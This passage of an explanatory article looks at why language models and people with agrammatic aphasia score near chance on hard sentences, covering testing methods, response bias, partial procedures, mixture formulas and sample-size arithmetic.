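# When language models score at chance on hard sentences: guessing or a partly working procedure

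## Hard sentences, chance scores and how models are tested

Language models, best known as the systems behind chatbots, are programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. One way to find out how much grammar a model has learned is to test it on sentences whose meaning can't be determined from their words alone. For example, *the dog that the cat chased* and *the dog that chased the cat* contain the same six words in a different order, but the cat does the chasing in the first phrase and the dog does in the second.

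Suppose a model answers the question "Which animal did the chasing?" for a hundred phrases like these, fifty of each kind, and gets fifty right. It may have picked an animal at random. It may have named the first animal every time, which is right only for phrases of the second kind. Or it may have found the two animals and the action correctly but, on many items, failed to match the animals to their roles. The score is 50% in each case, but anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know which case it is.

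### The sentences

English usually puts the doer first, then the action, then whoever or whatever undergoes it, as in *The boy kicked the ball*. Linguists call this order canonical and sentences that depart from it non-canonical. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) pairs that sentence with its passive, *The ball was kicked by the boy*, which is non-canonical because the ball comes first. This passive is a weak test of grammar because a reader who knows that balls don't kick boys could ignore the grammar and still get the event right. Test-makers therefore prefer reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly act on the other, as with the dog and the cat. Some go further and use sentences whose grammatical meaning contradicts world knowledge, such as *The bartender was blended by the cocktail* in *A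 Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026).

In *the dog that the cat chased*, the clause *that the cat chased* is an object relative, because the dog is the object of the verb *chased*. In *the dog that chased the cat*, the clause *that chased the cat* is a subject relative, because the dog is the subject of the verb. People find object relatives harder, and *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) cites thirty years of experiments in which readers took longer to read them.

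An object relative in the middle of a sentence is also the simplest nested clause, with one level of nesting, as in *The cat that the dog chased meowed*. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses a single set of sentences for both types. Sentences get harder when another clause is nested inside the first, as in *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. Three nouns come before any verb, and the verbs pair with them in reverse order: the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat.

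Garden-path sentences are hard for a different reason. In *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. But *ran* needs a subject, and the only candidate is the deer. The reader has to give up the first analysis, and the sentence leaves open what the man hunted.

### Two ways of testing, and the chance level of each

The first method compares probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

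P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The tester gives the model a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, and counts the answer as correct if the model assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 studies, gives the example *Many girls insulted themselves* against *Many girls insulted herself*. If the model's preferences are unrelated to the grammar, it favours the grammatical sentence half the time, so the chance level is 50%. This holds only if the two sentences are otherwise equally likely, which is why the pairs have to be minimal.

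In the second method, the tester asks a question with a fixed set of possible answers. With k options, each correct equally often, the chance level is 1/k, or 50% for a balanced yes/no test. If "yes" is the correct answer for a share p of the items, and a model says "yes" with probability q whatever the sentence, its expected accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When p is one half, this is 50% for any q, so always saying "yes" has the same expected score as flipping a coin. When "no" is always correct, the formula reduces to 1 − q, and a model that ignores the sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 100%. Emura and Sugawara balanced their questions. Garden-path questions usually lack this balance, because the correct answer to the natural question, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", is always "no".

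The testing method alone can change a model's score. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined a set of short who-did-what-to-whom puzzles on which earlier work had reported poor results for models. Llama-2-70B, an older model from Meta, gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item, although it had done much worse when prompted to write out its answers. A model can therefore score low on direct questions because it has trouble answering them, even when it has no trouble with the sentence itself.

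### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve layers, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has eighty. The list for a token at a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

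Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head compares that token's state with the states of the earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's state. The rest of the layer transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the output readout turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and normalisation turns these scores into probabilities.

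*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) explains that a model of this kind computes each token's states once, when it reaches the token. The model can use those states when it processes later tokens, but it cannot change them. The two dog-and-cat phrases both begin *the dog that*, so the states for those three words are identical in both, and the information about who chased whom has to be in the states from the fourth word onward. Likewise, in the garden-path sentence, the model computes its states for *the deer* before it reaches *ran*, so any correction has to be in the states at later positions.

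### Where models stand

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports the broadest recent comparison, in which people and 31 models answered the same questions about seven sentence structures. The structures were four kinds of garden path, doubly nested clauses, "depth-charge" sentences and "interference" sentences. Depth-charge sentences combine several negations, as in *No head injury is too trivial to be ignored*, which literally means that one can ignore any head injury. Interference sentences are ordinary reversible object relatives with two similar nouns, as in *The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain*, with a question about whether the barber did the climbing. Most structures had 40 items, each with a hard sentence and an easier baseline.

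Each person saw a single test item, presented one word at a time at 400 milliseconds per word, and had five seconds to answer one question. The models received the whole sentence after a few worked examples, in eight versions of the prompt, and were scored on the probabilities they assigned to the right and wrong answers. Amouyal and colleagues intended the worked examples to contain none of the seven structures, but one of their prompts includes *The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday*, which has the same structure as an interference item and may have helped the models on those items.

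People averaged 28.3% on the hard sentences, well under a coin flip, in part because a missed deadline counted as an error. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, averaged 93.7% on the three structures that are not garden paths and 46.8% on the four that are. Scores near 50% turn up in models of very different strength:

| Structure | Model | Hard sentence | Easier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
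| Doubly nested clauses | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 77% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 49% | 89% |
| | GPT-5 | 98% | 95% |
| Interference (object relatives) | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 51% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 51% | 80% |
| | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Depth charge | Qwen3-0.6B | 51% | 51% |
| | o3-mini | 49% | 91% |
| | GPT-5 | 83% | 94% |
| Garden path (*While the man hunted …*) | o3 | 49% | 37% |
| | GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

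Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and the number after each name is the model's parameter count in billions. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini also ran at low reasoning effort. Small differences here mean little, because on 40 items, answering by coin flip would score between 35% and 65% about 95% of the time.

The baseline column helps show whether the hard grammar is responsible for a low score. Qwen3-1.7B falls from 89% to 49% when the clauses are nested, so nesting very likely causes the drop. Qwen3-0.6B gets about 51% on both depth-charge sentences and their easy versions, which suggests that it cannot do the task at all, whatever the grammar. The model o3 scores 49% on the garden path but even lower on the reordered sentence *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*, so the garden path is very unlikely to explain its low score.

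GPT-5's 98% on nested clauses also needs a caveat, because the question always concerns the innermost clause ("Who did the student like?") and a model can answer it without connecting the outer nouns to their verbs. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked about every participant, at one to six levels of nesting. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from roughly 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth, and accuracy fell more on implausible sentences as the nesting deepened. The models wrote free-form answers, so a blind guess would seldom be right, and 52% is far above chance.

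Other results on nesting depend on the model's size and the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments on subject–verb agreement in which earlier transformers were almost perfect on short nested sentences but below chance on long ones. A much larger model, given a few examples first, did better than people on nearly all of the same structures.

Strong models have little trouble with simple reversals of who did what. On Goldberg and colleagues' puzzles, OpenAI's o1 made no errors, GPT-4 scored 81%, and people who could not reread the statement scored 73%. In Emura and Sugawara's tests, o3-mini and o4-mini scored close to 100% even on sentences like the one about the cocktail while doing sums at the same time. However, Emura and Sugawara had first removed any construction on which a model scored below 80% without the sums. For every model, this removed two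 double-object constructions (such as *sent the friend the gift*).

### Garden paths and step-by-step reasoning

Strong models have most often looked weak on garden-path sentences, and an earlier study shows why their scores are hard to interpret. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used 45 sets of sentences, 24 from Christianson and colleagues' 2001 experiments on human readers and 21 they wrote themselves. Within each set, they varied the word order (garden path or reordered) and the plausibility of the noun as an object (hunting a deer or hunting a child). Another 24 sets used verbs like *wash*, which are reflexive when they have no object ("the boy washed" means that he washed himself). Ten people answered each question. They were right on 95.4% of simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", and on 37.0% of questions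 about the tempting misreading. The best model, o1-preview, reached 78%.

Plausibility had a larger effect on people than word order did. They often said that the man hunted the deer even when the sentence was not a garden path, presumably because a man hunting near a deer would be expected to hunt it. According to the study itself, the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", but its scoring accepts only "no". Some of the answers scored as wrong, from both people and models, are therefore reasonable inferences rather than parsing errors. But the question does not explain all the errors. When asked to split each sentence into two statements, almost all the models were right more than 90% of the time on the reordered versions and did worse on the garden paths.

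In this study, prompts that told the models to write out their steps before answering made no significant difference. The later comparison used models trained to reason at length, and the effect of reasoning varied by model. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 gained 55 percentage points on the *While the man hunted* type and between 29 and 47 on the other garden paths, and its average over all seven structures rose to 88.9%. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gained more than 30 points on nested clauses, which put both well above chance. Qwen3-0.6B lost 27 points on nested clauses and 46 on interference sentences, where its score fell to about 6%. Chance cannot explain a score that low on a question with two options, so the reasoning either consistently led the model to the wrong option or broke the answer format.

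Reasoning removes most of the difficulty for a strong model but can make a very weak one perform worse. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in these comparisons, so the leading models of late 2026 probably score at least as high. Near-chance scores on nested clauses and object relatives come mainly from small models.

### Which models researchers can look inside

Most of the evidence about what happens inside language models also comes from those small ones. Reading hidden states requires a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, and the leading companies don't release the weights of their strongest models. Outside researchers therefore work with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In Graichen and colleagues' review, four early models (BERT, its multilingual version, RoBERTa and GPT-2) account for 62% of all results, and only 19% of the studies intervene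 on a model's internal activity. BERT and its relatives also read a sentence in both directions at once, so the point about earlier states staying fixed does not apply to them.

Newer work includes larger models. Ding examined 24 open models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which concerns who is to leave in *John promised Mary to leave*, includes Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-0.6B is useful for studying chance scores because it is one of the models that score near 50%, but applying its results to much larger systems is riskier. Wilson and Frank taught several small models, among them GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a made-up verb, *blorked*, in active sentences only, and then tested it in the passive. With nouns that fit no existing English verb, every model did worse on the passives than on the actives, while people showed no reliable difference. A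 small model's handling of the passive may therefore depend on the particular verbs it has met, but these experiments don't show whether that is still true of a model a thousand times larger.

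## What guessing means, and what else produces a chance score

Guessing means answering in a way that carries no information about the structure an item tests. To make this exact, take the question "Which animal did the chasing?" and record each answer as the first or the second animal named in the sentence. A model that guesses names the first animal at the same rate whether or not that animal did the chasing:

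P(answers "first" | the first animal chased) = P(answers "first" | the second animal chased)

If each animal is the chaser in half of the sentences, expected accuracy is 50% whatever this shared rate is, as on a balanced yes/no test.

Suppose a test has two balanced options, and a model chooses the first at rate a when that option is correct and at rate b when it is wrong. Expected accuracy is then ½a + ½(1 − b), which equals 50% only if a = b. But a model that gets every short sentence right and every long one wrong also satisfies this equation over a test with equal numbers of each. On the short sentences alone it has a = 1 and b = 0, so it isn't guessing. Guessing therefore requires a = b within every group of items that a tester could pick out without seeing the answers, such as the short sentences or the ones about dogs. No tester can check every such group, so a verdict of guessing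 depends on which groups the tester checked.

### Models that never flip a coin

The definition concerns how answers vary between items, not between runs. Testers often run language models without randomness, so the same item always gets the same answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count the words in short lists. He ran each condition with ten random seeds and got ten identical outputs every time. Shown the word *apple* ten times, Llama-3.2-1B always answered "8". A repeatable answer can still be a guess. The model is guessing if a quirk in how it handles the word *otter* determines its answer and that quirk has no connection with who chased whom.

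Ten identical runs count as only one observation, so the tester has to change the item to learn more. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) does this by asking each question again with altered answer choices. Someone picking at random among five options would get six or more of ten versions right only 0.6% of the time.

A model that always picks the first option is also guessing, as long as the test lists the right answer first equally often for each structure. The same is true of a model that relies on an irrelevant word, such as one that answers "the dog" whenever the sentence contains *yesterday* and "the cat" otherwise. Its answers vary from item to item, but they carry no information about who chased whom if *yesterday* is equally common in both structures. If *yesterday* instead appeared in 40 of the 50 sentences where the dog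 does the chasing and 10 of the 50 where the cat does, the model would score 80% without using grammar.

### Five sources of a chance score

The simplest explanation for a chance score is that the model lacks information about the sentence's structure. It never works out who chased whom, for example, and something unrelated determines each answer. This may be why Qwen3-0.6B scored about 51% on both depth-charge sentences and their easy versions, although a fixed preference for one answer could produce the same scores.

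The second source is such a preference, or response bias. The model favours one answer, such as "yes" or the first option, so strongly that it gives that answer whatever the sentence is. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between texts written by people and by models. Across 27 runs, the share of trials on which the model chose the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. A model that always chose the first text would score exactly 50%. The favoured position differs between models. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that older ChatGPT and Llama models leaned towards the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last.

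A system with a weaker bias can still score well. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) got 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions, but it chose option D 22 times, about twice as often as in an even spread. Asking again with the options reordered and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 92%. Only four answers changed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Offsetting heuristics are surface rules that are right on some items and wrong on others. In *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023), accuracy was 0% on some subtests of BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs, and 100% on others, for an overall score of around 50%. *Encoded but Not Decoded* reports a smaller case, using sentences like *John told Mary to leave*, where the nearer noun, Mary, is the one who leaves, and *John promised Mary to leave*, where it is John. On 48 such sentences, the instruction-tuned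 Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 50% under one scoring method. It was right on 17 of the 24 *told*-type sentences and 7 of the 24 *promised*-type sentences, so it chose the nearer noun 17 times in each group. By the definition above, the model was guessing about the structure, even though it systematically preferred the nearer noun.

Fourth, a model may have a partial procedure, meaning an internal computation that carries out some of the steps needed for the answer, or all of them but only on some items. Counting is an example of success on only some items. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols in sequences of increasing length. Apart from a few isolated slips, Claude Fable 5 was exactly right at every length up to 317, then went from success to failure within a narrow range of lengths. Its average accuracy over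 lengths from 1 to 634 would be about 50%, which would misdescribe its behaviour at almost every length.

Finally, a model may complete the analysis and lose the result before it answers. Venkatesh trained probes, small models that read a property of the input from hidden states, to predict how many words were in a list that repeated one word. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes recovered this number almost perfectly from every layer after the initial embedding. At layer 14 of 16, one component changed the leading candidate to "8", while the correct "10" stayed among the top five. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes similar late suppression when models count the letters in a word. But Venkatesh's probes used only 13 prompts, and a list of identical words gets longer as the count rises, so the probes may have detected length rather than a count. Dai and Fan also found a trace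 of the count in six open models at lengths where the answers were wrong, but they could not read off the exact number anywhere. This evidence makes it plausible that models lose the result, but it does not show that they completed the analysis.

### How much success a chance score allows

Suppose a model's procedure finishes on a share p of the items and gives the right answer whenever it finishes. On the rest, the model's accuracy is w. Then:

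accuracy = p + (1 − p)w

Solving for p gives p = (accuracy − w) / (1 − w). If w is the chance level, this is the correction for guessing that psychologists apply to test scores. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how well people recognise crowded letters and shapes, notes that the usual justification treats guessing as an independent process. For language models that assumption is often doubtful, and the answer depends heavily on it:

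| Accuracy on unfinished items (w) | p if the total score is 50% | p if the total score is 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guesses between two options) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0% (always wrong) | 0.50 | 0.58 |

If a model finishes some items and guesses on the rest, its expected score on a two-option test is above 50%. A true score of 50% therefore can't mean that the model understands some of the sentences and guesses on the others. For p to be above zero at that score, w has to be below one half, so the model must be wrong more than half the time on the items it doesn't finish. A rule that reverses the roles can produce this pattern, but random failure can't. A tester who suspects partial success at exact chance should look for a group of items with accuracy well below 50%. The same arithmetic applies to people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage,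 when they score near 50% on reversible sentences.

A single score can't fix both p and w. Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, get a second equation by moving the right answer between positions. They assume that a model reasons on a share R of trials and is then always right, follows a favoured position on a share M, and guesses among k options on the rest. The difference between its accuracy with the answer in the favoured position and elsewhere gives M:

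M = (A_favoured − A_elsewhere) / (1 − 1/k)

In their example with four options, accuracies of 80% and 45% give M = 0.47, which leaves about 0.27 each for reasoning and guessing. Real models also show such differences. On 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right about 43% of the time when the correct answer was always option A and 24% when it was always D.

The method gives wrong results for two simple models. The first always picks option A, so it is never right when the answer is elsewhere. Radha and Goktas assume that a model following its favoured position still has a 1/k chance of being right in that case, and with four options their formula puts this model's M at 133%. The second model answers two-option questions and gets half of them right and the other half wrong, whatever the order of the options. The method attributes all its answers to guessing when applied to the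 whole test, but when applied to each question separately it gives a reasoning share of 100% for half of the questions and −100% for the others. An impossible value like this is useful because it shows that the errors are systematic.

### One hundred items, five models

A test that can tell the sources apart needs more variety than the two dog-and-cat phrases. Take 25 sets of animals and actions, and put each set into four constructions:

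- *the dog that chased the cat* (the dog did the chasing)
- *the dog that the cat chased* (the cat did)
- *the dog that was chased by the cat* (the cat did)
- *the dog that the cat was chased by* (the dog did)

That makes 100 items. Each question offers both animals as options, and the right answer is listed first on 50 items. Five imaginary models, one for each source, all score 50%. Each middle column shows how many of 25 items a model gets right.

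| What the model does | *that chased the cat* | *that the cat chased* | *that was chased by the cat* | *that the cat was chased by* | First-listed option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out nothing and picks an animal at random | 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 48 |
| Works out nothing and picks the first-listed option | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 100 |
| Names the first animal in the phrase | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
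| Names the subject of *chase* and ignores the passive | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Works out the chaser, then picks the first-listed option | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 100 |

The model that names the subject has a partial procedure with p = 0.5 and w = 0. It always finds the grammatical subject but never takes the last step of checking whether the verb is passive.

Scoring each construction separately distinguishes the first-animal rule and the subject procedure from each other and from the other three models. The random picker would get all 25 items of a given construction right about once in 33 million tries. Counting how often each model chooses the first-listed option distinguishes the random picker from the two models that always choose it. Reversing the order of the options confirms this. Those two models switch animals on every item, the random picker switches on about half, and the first-animal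 and subject models never switch.

The two models that always choose the first-listed option give the same 100 answers, so those answers can't be used to tell them apart. A tester has to examine the models' internal activity, for example with a probe trained on some sets of animals and tested on others, and then check that changing the relevant activity changes the answer. If the bias were weaker, making the options more even might let a model's analysis of the sentence show in its answers.

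A model with a position bias can score at chance even when its results are averaged over both option orders. If it always picks the first option, it is right on each item in one order and wrong in the other, so its average is exactly 50%. *Encoded but Not Decoded* reports that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, tested on the same 48 sentences as above, scored exactly 50% on the *told* type and on the *promised* type when its forced choices were averaged over both orders. Always choosing one position would produce these scores, but other patterns could too.

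The procedure of finding the subject of *chased* also gives the same answers on all 100 items as a simpler rule, which is to name the last animal before the verb. To separate the two, the tester needs new items such as *the dog that the cat near the horse chased*, where the subject is the cat but the last animal before the verb is the horse. If the model names the horse, it was following word order rather than analyzing the grammar.

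Developmental psychologists have long designed tests in which different strategies fail on different items. In the balance-scale task, children predict which side of a scale will go down, or whether it will balance, given the number of blocks on each side and their distance from the centre. The psychologist Robert Siegler divided the items into six types, described in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, so that children who consider only weight fail on different types from children who also consider distance. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* grouped children by their answers to such items. One group scored 37% overall and was near the chance level of one third on almost every type. Another scored only 43%, but its answers fitted a rule based on weight alone.

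### How many items a test needs

The five models above were all constructed to score exactly 50. A real coin-flipper gets exactly 50 out of 100 only 8% of the time, and its usual range depends on the number of items:

| Items | Range that contains a coin-flipper's score at least 95% of the time | Chance that a model with a true accuracy of 58% scores above that range | Largest p that fits an observed 50% |
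|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6–14 right (30–70%) | 9% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 40–60 right (40–60%) | 31% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 469–531 right (46.9–53.1%) | over 99% | 0.06 |

A model that finishes the procedure on 16% of the items and guesses on the rest has a true accuracy of 58%. A 100-item test would fail to distinguish that accuracy from chance more than two times in three. The last column makes the same assumption about guessing and uses the upper end of the Wilson interval, a standard way to give an error range for a proportion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval or a Bayesian one for small tests, because the usual formula gave ranges that were too narrow in the paper's simulations. By the same calculation, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 49% on 40 nested-clause items, could be fully analysing more than a quarter of them.

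When a score doesn't differ significantly from chance, the test has not detected an effect, but there may still be one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then testing whether the data rule out effects at least that large.

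Suppose a tester treats any true accuracy between 45% and 55% as close enough to chance. Under the usual normal approximation, the tester can conclude at the 5% level that a model scoring exactly 50% is in this range only if the test has at least 271 items. To have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion about a model that guesses at random, the tester needs about 860 items. Few published tests on hard sentences have nearly that many for a single construction.

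These numbers also assume that the items are independent, but the 100 items above use only 25 sets of words. If a model treats all four dog-and-cat phrases similarly, they provide less information than four unrelated phrases. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such grouping are unreliable.

### Guessing after a partial analysis

A model can guess and also follow a partial procedure, because guessing describes how its answers relate to the tested structure, while a partial procedure is a kind of computation. For example, a model may identify the two animals and the action, fail to work out who did what, and then pick an animal at random. It has done part of the analysis but is guessing about the roles. This is consistent with a score of exactly 50% under the mixture formula, because p counts only the items on which the procedure finishes, and here it never does. A true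 score of 50% therefore rules out a model that fully succeeds on some items and guesses on the others, but it doesn't rule out one that starts the analysis on every item and never finishes, however much of the analysis it completes.

More answer options can reveal a partly working procedure. For example, a test might ask "Who called the man?" about the sentence *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. If the options are the man, the teacher and the student, a model that rules out the man and guesses between the other two scores 50%, while chance is 33%. If the test offers only the teacher and the student, the same model scores at chance. In general, a model that correctly narrows k options to m and then guesses has an accuracy of 1/m.

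Scoring rules from education give credit for narrowing down the options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six such rules on 31 models, using general-knowledge and science questions. Under elimination scoring, the model lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns the share of wrong options it removes, or nothing if it removes the right one. Under negative marking, a model loses 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer among n options, so blind guessing earns zero on average. A model that has narrowed four options to two averages a third of a point per question. Elimination scores also depend on how readily a model rules options out, and the Llama 3.1 models did not do so readily.

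With more options, the errors can also help show whether a model is guessing. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and choose the two cards they must turn over to check it. There are six possible pairs, so chance is about 17%. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported that models near chance still favoured particular wrong pairs. Dai and Fan found errors that preserved most of a correct count. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers on inputs longer than it could reliably count, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Other wrong answers in their data were round numbers regardless of the true count, and those look much more like guesses.

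Children can also combine a partial procedure with guessing. *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* describes Siegler's four rules. In the third, a child considers both weight and distance but doesn't know what to do when one side has more weight and the other has the greater distance. If the child guesses on these conflicts, they will score at chance on a test made up only of conflicts and higher on a test that includes easier items, even though they use the same procedure on both.

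Evidence may also be weak on every item, with no division into finished and unfinished ones. Researchers have debated this possibility in visual memory. On one account, people remember a few items and guess about the rest, and a mixture formula estimates the share of guesses. *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection* describes a rival model in which every memory is imprecise, to varying degrees, and nobody purely guesses. When researchers fitted the mixture formula to data from this rival model, they still got a nonzero estimate of guessing. *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* found that when people reported remembered colours, their responses clustered around the true colour even with many items to remember. At least some of the responses that might have passed for guesses therefore carried information.

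Language models can also have weak evidence of this kind, and a forced choice may hide it. Suppose we measure a model's preference for "the dog" as the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of "the cat". Suppose also that this preference is the sum of a fixed bias of 2 and a structural contribution, which is +0.5 when the dog did the chasing and −0.5 when the cat did. The totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model always answers "the dog" and scores 50% on a balanced test. Its answers meet the definition of guessing, but its probabilities shift in the right direction on every minimal pair, and subtracting the bias would raise its accuracy to 100%.

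## The same question about people with aphasia

Aphasia researchers argued about what chance scores mean long before anyone tested a language model. The argument concerns people with agrammatic aphasia, who speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar, usually because a stroke damaged the area around Broca's region in the left half of the brain. In 1976 Caramazza and Zurif found that these patients often scored at chance on reversible non-canonical sentences, but did well on sentences with the same structure when only one reading made sense.

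In the usual test, a patient hears a sentence and chooses between two pictures of the same event, one with the roles reversed. Researchers came to treat scores above chance as understanding, scores below chance as the use of a wrong rule, and scores near 50% as guessing. The dispute is over whether patients who score near 50% are guessing.

### A lost trace, two agents and a guess

The best-known theory that patients guess is the linguist Yosef Grodzinsky's trace deletion hypothesis. It assumes that some phrases have moved away from the position where they get their role in the sentence. The verb *chase* gives the role of agent, or doer, to the noun before it and the role of the one being chased to the noun after it. In *the man that the woman is chasing*, no noun follows the verb. Many linguists therefore assume a silent marker there, called a trace, which receives the second role and passes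 it back to *the man*.

Grodzinsky, in *A blueprint for a brain map of syntax*, derives the chance score in five steps:

1. Brain damage removes the traces from the patient's mental representation of the sentence.
2. *The woman* stands directly before the verb, so the grammar still makes her the agent.
3. *The man* gets no role, because the trace that should have passed it on is missing.
4. The picture task requires a role for everyone. The patient falls back on a rule of thumb, which is that the first noun is the agent.
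5. The sentence now has two agents. The grammar favours the woman, the rule of thumb favours the man, and the patient guesses.

Losing the trace does no harm in *the woman who is chasing the man*, because the first noun is the agent. In Chinese, a relative clause comes before its noun, so the hypothesis predicts that patients will do well on object relatives and score at chance on subject relatives, the reverse of the English pattern. Grodzinsky cites three studies that found this reversal, which a general difficulty with object relatives could not explain.

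The fifth step is less secure. Grodzinsky concedes that the conflict leads to a score of 50% only if the grammar and the rule of thumb have equal weight, which researchers had not yet established. If the rule of thumb were stronger, patients would score below chance. He also assumes that patients taking a two-picture test can only get a sentence type right, get it wrong or guess. This leaves out a patient who understands some object relatives and reverses the roles in the others.

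On Grodzinsky's account, the patients have a partial procedure and also guess. They identify both people, the action and one of the roles in every sentence, but never work out the other role.

Many critics objected to other parts of the theory. Kay (2000), in *Comprehension deficits of Broca's aphasics provide no evidence for traces*, argued that traditional grammatical concepts explain the data more simply. Dick and Bates (2000), in *Grodzinsky's Latest Stand*, pointed out that the same pattern of difficulty appears in many other populations, which makes it poor evidence about one brain area. A 1996 review by Berndt, Mitchum and Haendiges found the predicted pattern in only a third of the patients it covered. Even if these critics are right, the patients who do score at chance could still be guessing.

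### How comprehension could fail with the grammar intact

Other researchers think that patients still know the grammar but can't always use it. Patil, Hanne and colleagues (2016) review several theories of this kind in *A Computational Evaluation of Sentence Processing Deficits in Aphasia*.

One possible explanation is slowed processing. In Haarmann and Kolk's 1991 computer model, a listener can build a phrase only while all its parts are active in memory at the same time. If words take too long to retrieve or fade too quickly, the first part is no longer active when the last one arrives.

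According to another theory, intermittent deficiency, the resources for parsing fail from time to time. Caplan and colleagues proposed it in 2007 after an experiment in which patients controlled the pace of each sentence they heard. The patients' listening times were close to normal when they went on to answer correctly and abnormal when they did not.

Dickey, Choy and Thompson's weakened-syntax theory is that patients build the right structure at normal speed, but it is too weak to suppress competing interpretations. In their eye-tracking study, patients looked towards the right object when they heard the verb, as healthy people did. On questions they got wrong, their gaze drifted to a competing object towards the end.

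If parsing fails only some of the time, a score near 50% combines sentences that patients understood with sentences they misunderstood. By the mixture formula, patients must then be wrong more than half the time when parsing fails. This would happen if they fell back on the first-noun rule.

### What seven patients looked at

Hanne, Sekerina and colleagues (2010), in *Chance in agrammatic sentence comprehension*, set out to test the guessing theory by recording where patients looked while they listened. They used German, which allows the object to come first in a simple sentence:

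- *Der Sohn fängt den Vater* ("The son is catching the father")
- *Den Sohn fängt der Vater* ("The father is catching the son")

The articles show who does what, because *der* marks the subject and *den* the object. Seven patients and eight healthy people of similar age heard 20 sentences of each kind, mixed with 40 passives. As each sentence began, two pictures appeared, one of the son catching the father and the other of the father catching the son. Participants pressed a button to choose a picture, and the researchers recorded their eye movements, answers and reaction times.

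All seven patients had scored above chance on canonical sentences and at chance on non-canonical ones in a screening test with 20 items of each type. The researchers counted any score from 20% to 75% as chance. They got this range by comparing each possible score with a hypothetical score of 10 out of 20, which they treated as a sample with its own error. Comparing each score with a fixed rate of 50% gives a narrower range of 30% to 70%. Under the researchers' rule, a patient with a true accuracy of 70% would score in the chance range about three times in four. The screening therefore doesn't show that each patient's true accuracy was 50%.

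In the main experiment, patients were right on 80.3% of the subject-first sentences and 46.4% of the object-first ones. Healthy participants scored 98.1% and 93.5%, after the researchers excluded one who got only 13 of the 20 object-first sentences right.

Patients took longer to answer than healthy people, and both groups were slower on object-first sentences. Hanne and colleagues also reported that patients answered faster when they were right than when they were wrong. This effect was significant in their main statistical model, but tests that make fewer assumptions about the data found no reliable difference for either sentence type.

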